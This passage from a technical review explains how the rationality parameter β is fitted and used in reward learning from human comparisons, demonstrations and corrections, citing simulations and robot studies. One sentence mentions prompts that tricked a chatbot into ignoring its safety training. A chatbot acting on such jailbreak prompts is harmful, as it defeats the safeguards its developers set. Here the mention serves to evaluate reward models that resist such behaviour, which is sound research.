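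Assuming a low value can still cause problems when the system decides what to ask. In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. With the default of 1 for both, the system overrated the demonstrations and underrated the comparisons, so it chose its questions badly. The same problem could arise with real people, because steering a robot can be much harder than saying which of two routes is better. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, and most of all when the system could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly.

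### Treating biased people as noisy

People also make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the system treated these people as merely noisy, with a β of 10, it sometimes ended up with a worse estimate of their goals than its initial guess. Using the wrong model harmed the system's inferences far more than the biases themselves did.

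For example, a short-sighted person in a grid world may walk to a small reward nearby because the large one is too many steps away to notice. A noisy but far-sighted person would do this only if they valued the near reward almost as much as the far one. A system that assumes the person is far-sighted will therefore overestimate how much they value the near reward.

A short-sighted person can be more informative than a perfect planner if the system models them correctly. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth 0 or 1. A perfect planner goes to the far reward either way, which reveals nothing about the near one. The short-sighted person goes to the near one only if it is worth 1, so the choice reveals which value it has. Random errors can also help if the system has the right β. Someone who never errs always picks the better option, whether the gap is 1 or 5. Someone with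 a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99% of the time when the gap is 5, so how often they err shows how strongly they prefer it.

Ghosal and colleagues' results were more favourable to the noisy model, since fitting β improved learning from short-sighted people, though not from optimistic ones. The two studies are compatible because Chan and colleagues kept β at 10, so their system treated misleading behaviour as reliable evidence. A fitted β can fall when the model explains someone's behaviour badly, and at zero the system keeps its initial guess. Fitting β can therefore limit the damage from a bias, but it can't recover the information in the biased behaviour. The system needs a model of the bias to do that, although Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough. Their results are all from simulations,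 so we don't know how large these effects would be with real people.

### Why fitting β requires a known reward

Choices depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, so they aren't enough to determine β. Ghosal and colleagues could fit β only because they told people which reward to pursue.

The method assumes that people choose as precisely when given a goal as when pursuing their own. This is doubtful because people's λ often changes from task to task. Even in the simulations, the best-fitting β for optimistic people varied considerably between rewards, although their bias was the same.

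Developers can also include "golden questions", whose right answers they know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats each rater's β as a level of commitment, from 0 for a rater who answers at random to 1 for one who is fully committed. Such questions show which raters are more accurate. But to estimate β, developers would also have to know how much better the right answer is than the others.

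### A separate β for each rater

If all raters judge by the same rewards, their choices show how their values of β compare. A rater whose log-odds are twice as large as another's on the same pairs has twice the β, whatever the differences in reward between the options. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues use this in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) to learn one shared set of rewards and a separate β for each rater. Their scale runs from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for a random one to −1 for an "adversarial" one, who tends to pick the worse option.

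Shejole and colleagues tested the method on about 250,000 judgements from 4,091 people about which of two faces was older. Allowing for differences between raters raised the share of pairs in the right order only from 79.0% to 79.2%. On a smaller set of judgements about which of two passages was harder to read, the share rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The benefit was much larger when they added simulated spammers, who made up as many as 44% of all raters.

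The people in the photographs have true ages, so a rater who disagrees with the others may well be wrong, but many questions put to chatbot raters have no correct answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

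Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 unit, 20% prefer the grant information by 10 units, and everyone has a β of 2. On average, the grant information is better by 1.2 units. But users choose it in only 30% of comparisons, so an ordinary reward model gives it a lower score.

A separate β for each rater doesn't solve this problem. With one shared reward, the model can explain the low-income students' choices only by giving them a negative β, which would label them as adversarial. If β can't be negative, they get a β of zero, and their choices have no more effect on the learned reward than coin tosses would, even though they choose more consistently than anyone else. The comparisons alone can't show which group is adversarial, because reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. That requires a further assumption, such as that most raters are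 honest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a rater's income "hidden context" because it affects the rater's choices but the reward model never receives it. They prove that a standard reward model ranks responses by how often each wins on average, which ignores how strongly people feel. Differences in values, random errors and conflicting instructions all affect the pooled comparisons in the same way. Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, since doing so can move the learned scores in their favour.

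Their alternative is to learn a range of possible scores for each response. The method detected the conflict in a data set where some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged harmlessness. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to prompts that had tricked a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. However, a wide spread shows only that raters disagree, and the cause could be different values or mistakes.

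Other researchers let values differ between raters and keep the noise the same. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), each rater has their own utilities, but the random shocks have the same scale for everyone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which each rater puts their own weights on a shared set of features. Such models could represent the low-income students correctly, but they would treat a careless rater as someone with weak preferences.

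*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't reveal how preferences are distributed among different types of rater, while rankings of three or more responses can. Suppose half the raters rank three responses as A, B, C and the other half as C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent. But in full rankings, the divided group always puts B second, whereas indifferent raters would produce all six orders.

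Even one β per rater may be too few. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that the same person can be reliable on one part of a task and unreliable on another. A doctor may judge medical advice well and computer code badly. A system that uses one β for both will give too little weight to the doctor's medical judgements and too much to the judgements about code.

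### Discounting judgements that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a different β for every comparison. One of their examples is a famous question about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects such a bias. The comparison then gets

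β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))]

where θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.88, and one with a D of 0.7 gets 0.12.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They simulated raters who picked the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, and trained a language model on these choices.

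| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Same β for every comparison | about 1.8% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% |

All the fixed values tested, from 0.1 to 1, gave about the same result. This makes sense, because a uniform β changes the size of the learned rewards but can't give the less popular answer the higher reward. When β varies, the correct answer can get the higher reward if the choices in its favour have, on average, more than three times the β of the choices against it. With five biased choices for every correct one, the correct choices would need more than five times the β, and accuracy fell to 53.5%.

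The method therefore depends on how accurately the judge identifies each bias. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there. They used known answers to choose θ and k too, so the method still needs calibration.

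The raters in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers could treat one answer to each question as correct. Real preferences are harder to classify. Someone who prefers a small reward today to a larger one next year may be short-sighted, or may need the money now. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model risks being paternalistic when it overrules what people say they want, but they say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

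### A low β as a warning about the model

Some robotics researchers take a low β to mean that the robot's model of a person may be wrong, and that the person may be choosing well. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, call β "model confidence". In their main example, a small drone has to fly past someone walking across a room. Its model assumes that people take the shortest path to their goal. If the person steps around spilled coffee that the drone can't detect, the detour looks irrational even though it is sensible.

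The drone starts with a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities each time the person moves. At a β of 10 per metre, a step that makes the walk 30 centimetres longer is 5% as likely as a direct one, while at 0.05 per metre it is almost as likely. When the person leaves the expected path, the drone's estimate of β falls, its predictions spread out, and it keeps a greater distance from the person.

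Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying past them. When people walked around the spill, a drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goals. When people headed for a destination that wasn't in the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

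Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply the same idea to learning goals. Their robot arm carried a cup, and its model included three features that a person might care about: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. They fixed the overall size of the weights on these features to make values of β comparable.

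Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand. When they had to keep a cup away from a laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct goal. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the model didn't include, β was low for every goal it did include. A robot that gets such a result could ask what the person wants or ignore the demonstration.

In another experiment, 12 other people pushed the arm to correct its movements while it worked. When a correction concerned something the robot's model didn't include, a robot with a fixed β changed its other goals by mistake. Estimating β reduced these errors significantly, and made no significant difference when the model included what people were correcting. People also noticed fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β, but they didn't feel that it understood them any better.

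β can be low even when the model includes the right goal. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the model's best path went straight down and then along the surface. Individual demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the robot could identify the goal clearly only by combining all twelve.

A high β can be misleading too. From one starting position, some people told to keep the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. From another starting position, the same instruction gave a low β for every goal. Varying the task can therefore reveal a mistake even when the model fits one version of the task well.
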